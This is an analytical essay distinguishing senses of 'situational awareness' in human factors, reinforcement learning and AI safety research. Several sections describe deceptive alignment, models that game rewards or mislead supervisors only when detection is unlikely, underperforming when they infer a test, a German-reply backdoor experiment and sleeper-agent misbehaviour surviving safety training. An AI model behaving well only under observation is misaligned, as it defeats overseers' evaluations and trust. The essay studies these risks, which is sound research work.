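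They expect training to encourage models to use this knowledge unprompted, because it improves behavior that earns reward. A model gives better-calibrated answers if it can tell what it knows, follows requests better if it understands what people usually want from AI systems, and chooses better between two approaches to a task if it knows which one it can carry out.

Ngo and colleagues worry that the same skill lets a model exploit flaws in its training selectively, when it expects nobody to notice. They also restate deceptive alignment in terms of situational awareness. A model with long-term goals of its own would recognise that scoring well during training makes its supervisors more willing to trust and deploy it, and makes the training algorithm less likely to alter its goals. The high scores then reinforce the goals that led the model to seek them. This depends on the model already having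 such goals, which situational awareness alone doesn't supply. Ngo and colleagues argue for that premise separately.

### Brad Pitt reads the newspaper

A spectrum is hard to test against because it has no point at which a model counts as situationally aware. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) supplied such a point by defining a model M as situationally aware if it meets three conditions.

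The first is that M knows the full development process of models like itself in technical detail, from training and testing to deployment. According to a footnote, M must understand this process about as well as a human machine learning engineer does.

The second is that M can recognise which stage of that process it is in. Berglund and colleagues require this only when the stages can be told apart.

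The third is that this knowledge is "self-locating". They take the idea from analytic philosophy and explain it with a story about Brad Pitt, who wakes up with such severe amnesia that he can't remember who he is. He picks up a newspaper and reads about an actor called Brad Pitt. He now knows several facts about Brad Pitt, but not that he is Brad Pitt. If he reads that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine for a serious illness, he won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt.

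A language model could be in the same position. It might have learned how developers test models like it for safety and what kind of answer scores well. If it hasn't learned that it is one of these models, it will recite the facts when asked but won't use them when it is being tested.

In an appendix, Berglund and colleagues turn the definition into something an experimenter could check, while disclaiming any view that their version is especially good. M knows a proposition if it answers "Yes" to every way of asking whether the proposition is true. The first condition is then that M knows a set of facts about how developers build models like it. The second is that, for any input from its training or test data, M knows the input is from training exactly when it is. The third brings in the reward R(y | x) that M would get for output y in response to input x:

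if M knows that ŷ is the output with the highest R(y | x), then M(x) = ŷ

In words, if M knows which output would earn the most, it produces that output.

This is observable, but it makes a motive part of a definition of knowledge. If a model understands that flattering the examiner would get it the top mark but answers honestly anyway, it fails the third condition and doesn't count as situationally aware. A model that knows it is in a test but says "No" when asked is also excluded, because only the knowledge it admits to counts. The informal definition avoids both problems because it doesn't require a model to act on what it knows.

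### Where would the knowledge come from?

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of documents. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a much smaller set of examples and on human ratings of its answers, until it behaves like an assistant.

Pretraining can easily provide the facts, because the documents include research papers, code and news about language models. This is enough for the first of Berglund and colleagues' conditions. It is less clear how a model would acquire the self-locating knowledge, because pretraining rewards it for accurately predicting what people wrote, not for describing itself accurately.

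Berglund and colleagues suggest that knowing about itself might help the model predict text. Suppose its training data include a paper on how researchers compiled an almost identical dataset. The paper might explain that they removed any document that matched an earlier one for 2,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes). If the current document has matched an earlier one for 1,999 tokens, a model that applied this rule to its own data could infer that the next token will differ. The paper might also list the people who had opted out of the dataset, or the date at which each source ended.

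These gains are tiny, and Berglund and colleagues recognize that a model trained on millions of documents may learn the same patterns from the examples themselves long before it can reason from a paper about them.

Their other suggestion is that situational awareness could emerge without improving the model's predictions. As a model's picture of the world becomes more detailed, the simplest version may be one that includes the model. Its training documents come mostly from American websites of the 2020s, which is a strange sample of all human writing but what one would expect if the reader were a language model. Text by similar models might also be unusually easy for it to predict. Berglund and colleagues call all this speculative. They thought that pretrained models at the level of GPT-3 had at best weak situational awareness and met neither the second condition nor the third. Their experiments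 tested only out-of-context reasoning, a possible ingredient of situational awareness in which a model uses facts from training that don't appear in the prompt.

Fine-tuning is the more obvious source, because human raters reward accurate statements by the model about itself. Berglund and colleagues noted that ChatGPT running on GPT-4 already seemed to have much better situational awareness than models that had only been pretrained. They thought that awareness from fine-tuning might be easier to control, and so less dangerous, than awareness that emerged in pretraining. But they were unsure how much new knowledge fine-tuning adds. It may only teach the model to say "I am a language model". As the story of Brad Pitt shows, that isn't enough, because the model must also use what it has read about language models when deciding how to act.

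### How far the definitions agree

Berglund and colleagues also give a short definition in their introduction that is much less demanding than the full one. Under it, a model is situationally aware if it is aware that it is a model and can recognise whether it is in training, testing or deployment. The model does not need an engineer's knowledge of how it was built. The 2023 evidence review uses almost the same definition but leaves out testing.

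| Definition | What the model must know | Must it recognise its current stage? | Must it use the knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | What shaped it, and where it stands relative to others | Not listed | Yes, to rank above GPT-3 |
| Ngo and colleagues | Whatever is relevant to itself and its context | Not listed, though it would count | Yes |
| Berglund and colleagues, short | That it is a model | Yes | Not stated |
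| Berglund and colleagues, full | How developers build such models, in technical detail, and that it is one | Yes | Yes, in the formal version |
| *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* | That it is an AI system | Yes | Not stated |

Because these definitions differ, a model can be situationally aware under one and not under another, even when people agree on what it can do. Suppose a chatbot knows it is an AI model and adjusts its answers to suit its own abilities, but cannot tell whether a given conversation is a test. Both Cotra and Ngo and colleagues would place it partway along their spectrum, but it meets neither of Berglund and colleagues' definitions.

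### Did the term come from human factors?

The citations don't show that the term was borrowed from human factors research. Cotra introduces it with "Let's use situational awareness to refer to", as if choosing a label, and none of her footnotes points to that field. Ngo and colleagues cite Cotra, and Berglund and colleagues cite both Cotra and Ngo. Neither paper's reference list includes Endsley. Neither includes Mankowitz, so the citations don't show a link to the risk sense either, although it was in print six years before Cotra's post.

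The human factors sense may still have had some influence. "Situational awareness" had long since spread from aviation into general English, and Cotra may have picked it up there without thinking of its origin. The only outside influence that Berglund and colleagues acknowledge on their definition is philosophy. They cite an encyclopedia article by Andy Egan and Michael Titelbaum on self-locating beliefs, which are beliefs about who and where one is, as opposed to what the world is like.

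## How do the two meanings differ, and do they have anything in common?

The two AI literatures don't cite each other, but ideas with separate histories can still be much the same. The basic difference here is that the risk sense describes how an agent chooses when outcomes are uncertain, while the safety sense describes what a model knows about its own situation.

| | Risk sense | Safety sense |
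|---|---|---|
| What varies, or what the system knows | How much average reward the agent gives up to change its chance of a very bad or very good outcome | What the model is, how developers make such models, and whether it is in training, in a test or in real use |
| Knowledge or disposition | A disposition to act | Knowledge, though the formal definition by Berglund and colleagues adds a disposition |
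| What kind of system has it | A reinforcement learning agent with one task, such as a simulated striker | A general model, in practice a large language model |
| Where it comes from | An objective that the designer chooses, such as reaching a threshold β | General training on text, and fine-tuning as an assistant |
| How it shows | The agent takes larger or smaller gambles as the task goes on | The model answers correctly about itself, or uses such facts unprompted |
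| Whether designers want more of it | Yes | Partly, because it makes a model more useful but can make safety tests less reliable |

The last row leaves out some disagreement about the safety sense. According to Berglund and colleagues, the danger arises when a model has goals its developers didn't intend and the people overseeing it underestimate what it knows about its situation. Such a model could pass a safety test the first time it encountered one. But the researchers also note that some plans for making AI safe rely on language models to do the research. Developers who follow those plans may want to include as much information about AI development as possible in the training data, and a model would need that same information to understand its own tests.

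### Four systems

Mankowitz and colleagues use "risk attitude" and "situational awareness" interchangeably. Taken literally, any agent that chooses between gambles would then have situational awareness, because even ignoring the spread of outcomes is a risk attitude. The term is useful only if it requires the attitude to change with the state of the task, as it does in their football example, so the cases below use that stricter reading.

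The 2016 striker can vary its risk attitude but knows nothing about its own situation. Each time it dribbles, it draws a kicking power at random from a bell curve with a fixed spread. The centre of the curve is

ω₀ + ω₁x + ω₂y + ω₃w + ω₄d

where x and y give the striker's position, w is its running total of reward, d is its distance from the goal, and the five ω's are weights that it learns. Because w is in the sum, the striker can become bolder or more careful during a match, even though the losing and winning styles that Mankowitz and colleagues report apparently came from separate training. Nothing in the sum represents the fact that the striker is a program or that an algorithm adjusted its weights. More training wouldn't help, because a training episode and an evaluation episode supply the same kinds of numbers.

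A language model can know its own situation without varying its attitude to risk. For example, a model taking a multiple-choice exam might recognise the format from published benchmarks and, if asked, say that it is a language model in a test. It gives its best guess to every question, and because wrong answers carry no penalty, it never has to choose between a safe option and a risky one. If the examiners offered it a series of gambles, it might always take the one with the highest average payoff, however much it had already won.

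The formal definition by Berglund and colleagues also leaves out risk. It represents reward as a single number, so it doesn't specify how a model should choose between a certain reward and a gamble.

A system can have both properties. Imagine a language model that trades shares and has to gain a set amount by the end of the quarter. It has one trade left and is 20 short. A safe trade would gain 5 for certain. A risky one would gain 30 with probability 0.3 and otherwise lose 10, for an average gain of 2. The model takes the risky trade because the safe one can't reach the target. If it were only 5 short, it would take the safe one. It also knows that it is an AI model, and it has worked out from a gap in the price history that the market is a simulation its developers built to test it.

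The developers could remove either property without changing the other. If they replaced the target with an instruction to maximise the average gain, the model would take the safe trade in both cases and still know that it was in a test. If they kept the target and repaired the price history, the model might no longer realise that it was in a test, but it could trade exactly as before.

The ordinary striker, which maximises expected return, would have neither property even if its training had succeeded. What it does next can't change the reward it has already collected, so its running total gives it no reason to take more or less risk. It would still dribble in one part of the field and shoot in another, but its attitude to risk would stay neutral and, like the other striker, it would not know what it is.

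Since all four combinations are possible, neither property implies or rules out the other. They could still be correlated in practice, if the same training that makes a model good at pursuing targets also gives it knowledge about itself. Finding out whether they are requires studying real models, not hypothetical cases.

### Is the risk sense a fair reading of Endsley?

Mankowitz and colleagues cite Endsley for the term, but their 2016 usage mostly doesn't fit her definition, because she separates understanding a situation from deciding what to do about it. Suppose two pilots meet the same three enemy aircraft. They agree on where the aircraft are, what they are guarding and what they will do next. One attacks and the other turns for home, because he is less willing to risk being shot down. If Endsley froze the simulator and questioned them, they would get the same score. The pilots differ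 only in their risk attitude, which Mankowitz and colleagues would call their situational awareness.

The same argument applies to a single agent. A striker could know the score, the time left and every player's intentions, yet take the same level of risk throughout the match. Endsley would consider its situational awareness excellent, even if she might disagree with its tactics.

The actual striker also has very little of the information she would want it to have. Its inputs include neither the score nor the clock. If the losing match and the winning match begin from the same positions, its inputs at kick-off are identical, because its running total is zero in both. The per-step reward for the state of the match soon gives it an indirect clue to the score, but not the score itself.

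The striker does even less that resembles projection, Endsley's third level. The closest thing is the critic, a component that estimates future reward during training. But the critic's estimate is a single number that doesn't describe where the goalkeeper will go, and the striker doesn't need it to choose an action after training.

However, an agent that gambles only when it is behind must have some information about how far behind it is, or it couldn't treat the cases differently. Behaviour that changes appropriately with the situation is therefore evidence that the agent can tell situations apart.

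Endsley's own account of experts strengthens this evidence. In her chapter for Gilson and colleagues, she describes Gary Klein's studies of fire commanders, who seldom compared courses of action. They usually worked out what kind of situation they faced and then recalled the right response, a stored sequence of actions that Endsley calls a script. If an expert goes straight from recognising a situation to acting, his actions are a fairly good guide to what he thinks is going on.

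Evidence of awareness isn't the same as awareness. Two fire commanders might recognise the same kind of fire but have learned different scripts for it, one more cautious than the other. Inferring awareness from good performance, then using it to explain that performance, is also open to the objection that the explanation is circular.

The wider definition that Mankowitz and colleagues gave in 2017 fits Endsley's account better. It describes an ability to vary behaviour, which can depend on time, space, the agent's internal state and outside factors. An agent must register these things in some way to respond to them, so the definition presupposes at least a little awareness. But it still describes how the agent acts, whether forcefully, defensively or cautiously, and leaves out how well the agent understands what it is responding to. It also assigns the awareness to the option, which is a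 course of action, while Endsley's account would assign it to whoever chooses that action.

Smith and Hancock, the other source cited in 2016, are a better match. They count directed action as part of awareness and require the goal to come from an arbiter outside the agent. A designer who sets β plays a very similar role. Smith and Hancock also call their graph for air traffic control a "risk-space", and each of its regions requires exactly one course of action.

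The resemblance is limited, because the risk in the risk-space is the danger of a collision, which is separate from a controller's attitude to that danger. Gilson and colleagues explain that either the arbiter or the controller may set the safety thresholds that divide the regions. A more cautious controller would set them so as to intervene while the aircraft were still further apart. Risk attitude therefore has a place in their scheme, as the position of the boundaries. The 2016 usage keeps these boundaries but drops most of the rest of the scheme. Yet a controller with sensible boundaries would still be dangerous if he didn't know where each pair of aircraft was on the graph.

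### Is the safety sense any closer?

Unlike the risk sense, the safety sense is mainly about knowledge. Two models could both realise that they were being tested, but one might answer honestly while the other flattered the examiner. They would be equally aware, as the two pilots were, under most of the safety definitions, though not under the formal one by Berglund and colleagues.

Endsley's three levels also apply fairly easily to a model's knowledge of its own situation. For example, a model working through a company's email might notice that every message has the same date and that no employee has a surname (perception). It might conclude that the company is fictional and that somebody is testing it (comprehension), and then predict that its developers will read the results before deciding whether to release it (projection).

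Endsley's situational awareness is an operator's knowledge of an environment, while the safety sense is largely about a model's knowledge of itself. The two overlap somewhat, since she expects a driver to know the state of his own car and a pilot that of his own aircraft. But she takes it for granted that the pilot knows he is a pilot. The pilots in her experiments also knew they were in a simulator, and she had no reason to ask them about it. For a safety researcher, whether the model knows that its task is a simulation may be the most important question.

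One could reply that Endsley's definition can cover this case. In her chapter for Gilson and colleagues, she allows what is relevant to change with the task. A pilot might need to track aircraft that he could ignore a minute earlier. If a model is trying to score well, or to get through training with its goals intact, then the people who grade it and how they grade it are relevant to its task. On this view, the safety sense is Endsley's definition with the model as the operator and its training as part of the environment.

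Endsley's concept of situation awareness covers only part of the safety sense, for which Berglund and colleagues set three conditions. The first is technical knowledge of how developers build models. Endsley would class this as background knowledge of the kind that experts keep in long-term memory, not as situation awareness. The second condition, recognising the current stage of development, is situation awareness in her sense because it concerns what is happening now. The third is that the model must know that these facts are about itself. Her theory has no counterpart to this, presumably because fighter pilots already know that the situation they are assessing is their own.

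The safety sense fits Smith and Hancock's definition less well, because they exclude introspection. In a footnote in Gilson and colleagues, they don't deny that people can direct their attention inwards, but argue that including this in the definition leads to philosophical disputes without settling practical questions. A model's recognition that it is in a test could still qualify, because a test is something in its surroundings, but its knowledge that it is a language model probably couldn't.

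Smith and Hancock also require the agent to adopt the arbiter's goals and actively pursue them. If the developers are the arbiter, a model that only pretends to share their goals doesn't meet this requirement, however well it understands its tests. It would then lack situational awareness under their definition, even though it is the kind of system that safety researchers worry about most. However, Smith and Hancock also allow goals that people set for themselves earlier, and a deceptive model might count as pursuing goals of that kind. The safety sense doesn't require any particular goals, because a model can understand its situation whatever it is trying to achieve.

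Overall, the safety sense is closer to Endsley's than the risk sense is, even though only the 2016 paper, which uses the risk sense, cites her. Like Endsley's, the safety sense concerns what someone knows, though much of what there is to know is now about the knower itself. The risk sense keeps the idea of an agent in a changing environment but replaces the agent's understanding of that environment with its willingness to take risks.

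### Acting on a recognised situation

In both AI senses of the term, a system's behaviour can depend on which situation it recognises. The striker plays differently depending on whether its total is above or below the threshold. Safety researchers fear a model that behaves well when it recognises a test and badly when it doesn't.

This similarity is real but weak, because the description also fits a thermostat and nearly every reinforcement learning agent, including the ordinary striker that has neither property. The similarity also holds only when a model uses what it knows about its situation. A model can know that it is in a test and still behave exactly as it would anywhere else.

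The two meanings are more closely connected when a model's knowledge of its own situation changes its attitude to risk. The share-trading model might turn down risky trades when it believed the market was a simulation, to look prudent, and accept them when it believed the money was real. Its attitude to risk would then vary with its circumstances, in this case whether it believed it was being tested.

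The trades alone wouldn't show whether the model was cautious because it had nearly reached its target or because it had recognised the test. To find out, the developers could repair the gap in the price history while keeping the amount still needed the same, then restore the gap and change the amount. If only the first change affected how cautiously the model traded, its caution would depend on whether it recognised the test.

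## Where do the meanings meet in the literature, and how can a reader tell them apart?

A reader is most likely to mistake the safety sense for the risk sense in discussions of reinforcement learning, where both senses appear alongside rewards, policies and penalties. The best example is the phrase "situationally-aware reward hacking", from Ngo and colleagues, which someone who knew only the 2016 football paper could reasonably expect to be about risk.

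Reward hacking means earning high reward by exploiting a flaw in how the designers assign it. Ngo and colleagues describe a policy for grasping a ball with a claw, which people trained by judging its attempts on camera. The policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp. Once it tried a position that earned approval, training reinforced that position, so the policy didn't need to know anything about cameras or judges.

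A situationally aware policy could behave as intended most of the time and exploit such flaws only where it predicted that nobody would notice. For example, it might agree with whatever opinions its supervisor had stated, or lie only when researchers' tools for inspecting its internals couldn't detect it. Ngo and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment with digital organisms (self-copying programs that evolve) as a precursor. The organisms evolved to recognise when researchers were evaluating them, stop the unwanted behaviour, and resume it afterwards.

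### Knowing the odds

A policy's attitude to risk need not change for it to cheat only when cheating is safe, even though this behavior looks like caution.

Suppose an honest answer earns a reward of 2. A misleading answer earns 10 if nobody notices and −20 if somebody does. If p is the chance of detection, the misleading answer earns on average

10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p

which is more than 2 whenever p is below about 0.27. Now suppose the policy maximises expected reward and knows that one supervisor catches 5% of misleading answers and another catches half. It will mislead the first, for an average of 8.5, and be honest with the second, because misleading him would cost it 5 on average. It is neutral about risk in both cases. Its behaviour changes because of what it knows about its supervisors.

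Risk attitude would affect the cut-off. A policy that was especially averse to large penalties might mislead someone only if p were below, say, 0.1. Two policies could therefore treat the same supervisor differently because they estimate p differently or because they weigh the penalty differently. Only the difference in their estimates of p concerns situational awareness in the safety sense.

### A film review in German

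The third experiment in Berglund and colleagues' 2023 paper is what they call a toy version of situationally-aware reward hacking. It tests whether text a model was given earlier can lead it to exploit a flaw in its rewards.

They first fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a small language model from Meta, on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots. One of these, Pangolin, answers every question in German. Each description appeared in 300 wordings, because models in an earlier experiment had rarely acted on a description they had seen in only one form. The training data contained no examples of Pangolin's replies. They trained a control model on nearly the same data, but without any descriptions of Pangolin.

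Both models then went through reinforcement learning. The prompt was in English, mentioned Pangolin and asked for a film review. The reward for a reply y was

R(y) = sentiment(y) + 10 × is_german(y)

where sentiment(y) is a score between 0 and 1 for how positive the review is, and is_german(y) is 1 if the reply is in German and 0 if it isn't. The obvious way to earn reward is to write a favourable review. The German bonus is a backdoor, worth at least ten times as much, and nothing in the prompt hints at it.

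The control model learned to write increasingly favourable reviews in English but never found the backdoor, and its reward levelled off at about 0.95. After 500 training steps, the model that had read about Pangolin was replying in German 88% of the time and its reward averaged 9.16, about 8.8 of which came from the German bonus. These are averages over 50 runs, and the two groups differ by far more than chance could explain.

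Risk attitude has no part in this result. The reward depends only on the text of the reply, so the same reply always earns the same amount. Every German reply earns at least 10 and no English reply earns more than 1, so a cautious model and a reckless one would both do best by writing German if they knew about the bonus. Both groups used the same standard training algorithm, and neither had a threshold to reach or a penalty for variable rewards.

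The control model was held back by missing information, not by caution about trying another language. In this kind of training, a model discovers new behaviour through randomness in its choice of words, and a model that has never connected Pangolin with German will almost never produce a German review by chance.

To study risk attitude with the same set-up, an experimenter would have to make the bonus for replying in German uncertain. A German reply might earn 30 half the time and lose 10 the other half, so the average bonus would still be 10. A model that maximised expected reward would still reply in German once it had learned the odds, but a model that ranked each option by its worst outcomes would go back to English.

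The experiment also shows only part of situational awareness in the safety sense. The model had to connect a name in the prompt with a fact from its training, which is out-of-context reasoning, but it didn't have to know that it was a language model or that it was in training. Berglund and colleagues write that even near-perfect scores in their simpler chatbot experiments wouldn't imply a dangerous form of situational awareness. The description had helped the model find the backdoor, but after the reinforcement learning it tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot.

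### One heading, several senses

The experiment could mislead a reader, but there is no sign that it has. Some surveys of AI research do mix up senses of "situational awareness", but they confuse Endsley's sense with the safety sense.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Awareness*, divide awareness into four types: metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. They adopt Endsley's definition of situational awareness and restrict it to information that isn't tied to any particular agent, to distinguish it from self-awareness. This restriction excludes much of the safety sense, because whether a model is being tested is a fact about that model.

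Li and colleagues list three parts of situational awareness that researchers evaluate in language models. "Contextual self-localization" is a model's ability to tell whether it is in training, evaluation or deployment, which their restriction seemed to rule out. "Environment and risk detection" is noticing important things in its surroundings, especially threats. "Situation-contingent decision-making" is adapting its behaviour to what it has understood, and their examples include models that deliberately do badly when they infer that someone is testing them.

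The word "risk" in this list can also mislead readers. It refers to dangers that a system might notice, and a system could be excellent at noticing them without trying to avoid them. The phrase "situation-contingent decision-making" would also describe the striker that stands on the ball when it is winning, although Li and colleagues don't apply the phrase to that kind of behavior.

Li and colleagues cite several benchmarks together, including SA-Bench and the Situational Awareness Dataset, as evidence that models are getting better at detecting risks in their environment. SA-Bench (Tang and colleagues, 2024) has three levels, which *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes as environmental perception, situation comprehension and future projection. These are Endsley's three levels applied to a language model. A question of this kind might describe a kitchen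 where someone has left a pan of oil on a lit stove, then ask what is in the room, what is wrong and what will happen next, all of which a model could answer without knowing that it is a model.

The Situational Awareness Dataset instead tests a model's "knowledge of itself and its circumstances", which is how *Me, Myself, and AI*, the 2024 paper that introduced the dataset, defines situational awareness. A model that scored well on it might still not notice anything wrong in the kitchen. Citing both benchmarks as evidence that models detect risk is therefore misleading, because only the kitchen benchmark comes close to measuring that ability.

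Two tables in *AI Awareness* illustrate the problem. One rates different creatures and machines on each type of awareness, and it gives flies high situational awareness but no metacognition or self-awareness. That rating makes sense if situational awareness means tracking one's surroundings, but not if it means knowing facts about one's own situation, such as whether one is in a laboratory. The same table gives high situational awareness to both self-driving cars and chatbots. The other table records whether each study focuses on situational awareness. It marks SA-Bench as doing so, but not the Situational Awareness Dataset or the paper by Berglund and colleagues, whose subtitle is "On measuring situational awareness in LLMs".

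These crosses follow from the definition that Li and colleagues chose, but the paper then uses the same studies as evidence of situational awareness. Li and colleagues rightly complain that existing benchmarks blend different forms of awareness and often don't specify which one they measure, but their own section on situational awareness has the same problem.

Chen and colleagues start from the other definition, in which a model has situational awareness if it knows facts about itself, can make inferences about its situation and acts on this knowledge. They cite Berglund and colleagues, among others, but their first example of a test is SA-Bench, followed by the Situational Awareness Dataset. They then pair the out-of-context experiments with a method for giving language models structured descriptions of a scene, which is meant to support people's situational awareness. Their survey aims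 partly to separate terms that people often conflate, and it distinguishes consciousness from awareness, but not awareness of a scene from awareness of oneself.

Risk attitude and self-knowledge meet in one study that Li and colleagues classify under metacognition. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing risky options in economic decisions, without describing the behaviour. The models could then describe it, for instance by reporting that they were inclined to take risks. Being able to report this risk attitude is a form of self-knowledge.

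### Robots, analysts and San Francisco

Endsley's sense is also common in robotics, where it applies to a machine instead of a pilot. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) sets out design principles for humanoid robots and uses her three levels. The robot should detect people, objects and surfaces, understand which are safe and which need attention, and anticipate how people will move and what hazards may arise. Research on self-driving cars uses the term similarly, for monitoring nearby vehicles and predicting what they will do.

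The title of *Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning* (2025) makes the paper easier to misread. In it, a robot sorts its sensor readings into "situations" by modelling the hidden process that best explains them. Unlike an earlier system for managing energy in hybrid vehicles, it doesn't need a person to label the situations in advance. This is knowledge of physical conditions. The robot needn't know that it is a robot, and its attitude to risk needn't change between situations.

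Other researchers still use the term for people, and ask how working with AI affects what an operator knows. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) deals with analysts who monitor an organisation's computer systems for attacks. It follows Endsley's model, but treats situational awareness as a feedback loop between the software, which processes large amounts of data, and the analysts, who understand the context. Because the awareness belongs to the two together, it is hard to attribute it to either one.

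Many people outside research know the phrase from *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, a long essay that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He argued that AI as capable as human researchers could plausibly arrive by 2027, and that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs, had situational awareness, meaning that they understood what was coming. The essay also discusses the danger of misaligned AI, so a reader could assume that its title refers to the safety sense. Aschenbrenner later gave the same name to an investment fund.

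The term may be getting broader still. *Just aware enough* (2026) reports that researchers increasingly use "situational awareness, or simply awareness" to discuss certain abilities of AI systems without implying that the systems are conscious. This aim is reasonable, but it means people may choose the phrase to avoid that implication rather than to identify a particular ability.

### What a mix-up can cost

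In the surveys, evidence for one ability is already used to support a claim about another. This matters because a high score can be good or bad depending on which ability it measures. A company that wants a model to monitor a chemical plant would be pleased to learn that it notices hazards and predicts what they will lead to, but a company about to test the model for safety would be less pleased to learn that it can recognise a test. Neither company could learn from a report of "high situational awareness" which of these abilities the model has.

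Searching the literature for "situational awareness" can also miss relevant work on either meaning. A reader interested in agents that vary their risk attitude will find the 2016 paper but miss nearly all of the later work, which calls this adapting risk sensitivity. A reader interested in the safety sense will get many results about aviation and miss *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which describes the central worry without using the phrase. Adding "reinforcement learning" to the search doesn't help much, because the phrase has several senses in that field.

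Laws and policies could have the same ambiguity. Suppose a rule required autonomous systems to "maintain situational awareness". A carmaker would read this as requiring its cars to keep track of the road. A language model developer might think it had to teach its model more about its own testing and deployment, which could make the model harder to test. Or suppose a rule required companies to report situational awareness as a dangerous capability. In Endsley's sense, the rule would cover every car with automatic lane-keeping. A one-sentence definition would prevent either misreading.

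### Three questions to ask of a passage

A reader can usually tell which sense a passage uses by asking who is aware, what they are aware of, and what measurement is supposed to show it.

| Use | Who is aware? | Of what? | What measurement shows it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human factors | A pilot or other operator | The environment of a task | Answers to questions when the simulation freezes |
| Risk sense | An agent, or one of its skills | Often nothing specific | How boldly it acts as the task goes on |
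| Safety sense | A model | What it is, and whether it is in training, testing or real use | Answers about itself, or behaviour that depends on such knowledge |
| Machine perception, including SA-Bench | A robot, car or language model | A scene or situation outside itself | Tests of perception, comprehension and prediction |
| Human-AI teams | People and software together | A shared task, such as defending a network | How well the team detects threats |
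| Aschenbrenner's essay | People | The pace of AI progress | None |

The 2016 paper by Mankowitz and colleagues uses "situational awareness" (SA) in the risk sense. Its list of contributions includes experiments that "exhibit an agent's ability to learn skills possessing SA". Attributing SA to skills is a strong hint of this sense, because a skill, such as a way of dribbling a football, can't know anything. The passage also doesn't mention anything the skills are aware of. The evidence is time-wasting in a football match, which is a change in how boldly the agent plays.

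According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a system has situational awareness if it knows what it is, can tell what circumstances it is in, and adapts its behavior to them. The second part would fit a self-driving car and the third would fit the striker, but the first fits neither. The way this awareness is measured shows that the paper means the safety sense. One test tells the model to respond in German if it is an AI and in English if it isn't, so the model must identify itself as an AI to answer correctly.

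That test and the Pangolin experiment both look for replies in German, but the replies are evidence of different things. In the Pangolin experiment, a German reply shows that the model has connected a chatbot's name with a description from its training data. The question about measurement therefore has to cover both the response and what it is evidence of.

The third passage comes from *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey that describes situational awareness as the capability of AI systems to "understand and interpret their environment in a comprehensive manner". The survey warns that a system without this ability may misread cues in its environment and do harm. This is Endsley's sense, applied to a machine's awareness of its surroundings. But the survey cites Berglund and colleagues for both the definition and the warning, and they use the safety sense. Their experiments provide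 no evidence about how well a system reads its surroundings.

The questions don't always have a single answer, because some writers define the term in one sense and measure it in another, as Chen and colleagues do when they cite SA-Bench. In those cases the measurement is the better guide, because the evidence supports only claims about what the researchers tested.

### Would narrower terms help?

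For the risk sense, the established term "risk-sensitive" is better than "situational awareness" because it doesn't suggest that the agent knows anything. It is also clearer than "risk-aware", which could mean that a system notices dangers, as in the list by Li and colleagues. However, "risk-sensitive" also describes an agent with a fixed level of caution, so "adaptive risk sensitivity" better conveys that the attitude changes during the task.

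The safety sense is a harder case. "Evaluation awareness", a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a good name for one part of it. The term specifies what the model recognises, suggests how to measure it, and is unlikely to be confused with a pilot's awareness of the airspace or an agent's attitude to risk.

*The Reasoning Trap* (2026) divides the safety sense of situational awareness into five levels, and evaluation awareness corresponds only to the second. At the first level, a system can identify itself as an AI. At the second, it can tell evaluation from deployment. The higher levels are understanding its own training, reasoning about how its outputs will affect its future, and predicting its own behaviour. A simple program that sorted prompts into tests and real requests by their formatting would have some evaluation awareness, though it might have no information about what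 it was or why anyone would test it.

The arguments of Cotra and of Ngo and colleagues depend on several of these abilities at once. To play the training game, a model has to know what its supervisors reward and where they make mistakes, and to recognise that this applies to its own answers. If writers replaced the broad term with "evaluation awareness", they would have no short name for that combination. Readers might also conclude that a model that can't recognise tests poses none of the dangers in these arguments, when it could still learn to flatter its supervisors in every conversation.

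Narrow terms can also take on second meanings. *The Reasoning Trap* calls its fourth level "strategic awareness" and defines it as reasoning about how a model's outputs affect its own "future existence, modification, or deployment". Carlsmith had already used the term in 2022 for a system's ability to represent what it would gain from having power. The two ideas overlap, but a model could reason about whether an answer would get it retrained without considering power over anyone.

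It is most practical to define "situational awareness" at first use, keep it for arguments about the whole cluster of abilities, and report each experiment under the name of the ability it tested. Researchers would then report a finding that models recognise tests as evaluation awareness, and a result like the Pangolin experiment's as out-of-context reasoning. Readers could decide how much either result implies about the other abilities.

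## Why does the safety meaning need tests of its own, and what do they measure?

Developers test a language model before release to predict how it will behave afterwards. This assumes that the model behaves the same way in both settings. If the model can tell a test from real use and behaves differently as a result, the prediction fails and the developers can't see this from the score. Berglund and colleagues call such cases "silent failures". For example, a model that is honest only during tests gets the same score as one that is always honest. To know how much a good score is worth, developers must therefore also measure whether the model can recognise a test.

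Suppose that before testing its model, a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that it is misaligned, meaning it has goals nobody intended. A model with good goals always passes the safety test, and a misaligned one that doesn't recognise the test passes one time in five. If no misaligned model could recognise the test, a pass would lower the chance of misalignment to about 2%. If every misaligned model recognised the test and behaved well during it, a pass would leave the chance at 10%. If half of them did, a pass would lower it to about 6%.

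Repeating the same kind of test helps less if some misaligned models can recognise it. If none can, a second pass brings the chance that the model is misaligned below 0.5%. If half can, the chance never drops below about 5%, however many of these tests the model passes, because the misaligned models that recognise the test pass every time. To lower it further, the developer has to learn more about whether this particular model can recognise tests.

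Further safety training doesn't always remove misbehaviour that depends on signs of deployment. Ngo and colleagues cite an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to misbehave when the date suggested deployment. In the largest models, the misbehaviour often persisted after safety training.

### What a striker's results already show

Risk attitude in reinforcement learning doesn't raise this problem, because researchers can directly sample the behaviour they want to know about. Mankowitz and colleagues counted their striker's goals and lost balls, and Schubert and colleagues counted their walking robots' falls. A cautious agent usually has a narrower spread of returns or fewer disasters, and anyone can check this by running the agent again. The striker has no information about being evaluated, so it can't change its behaviour for a test.

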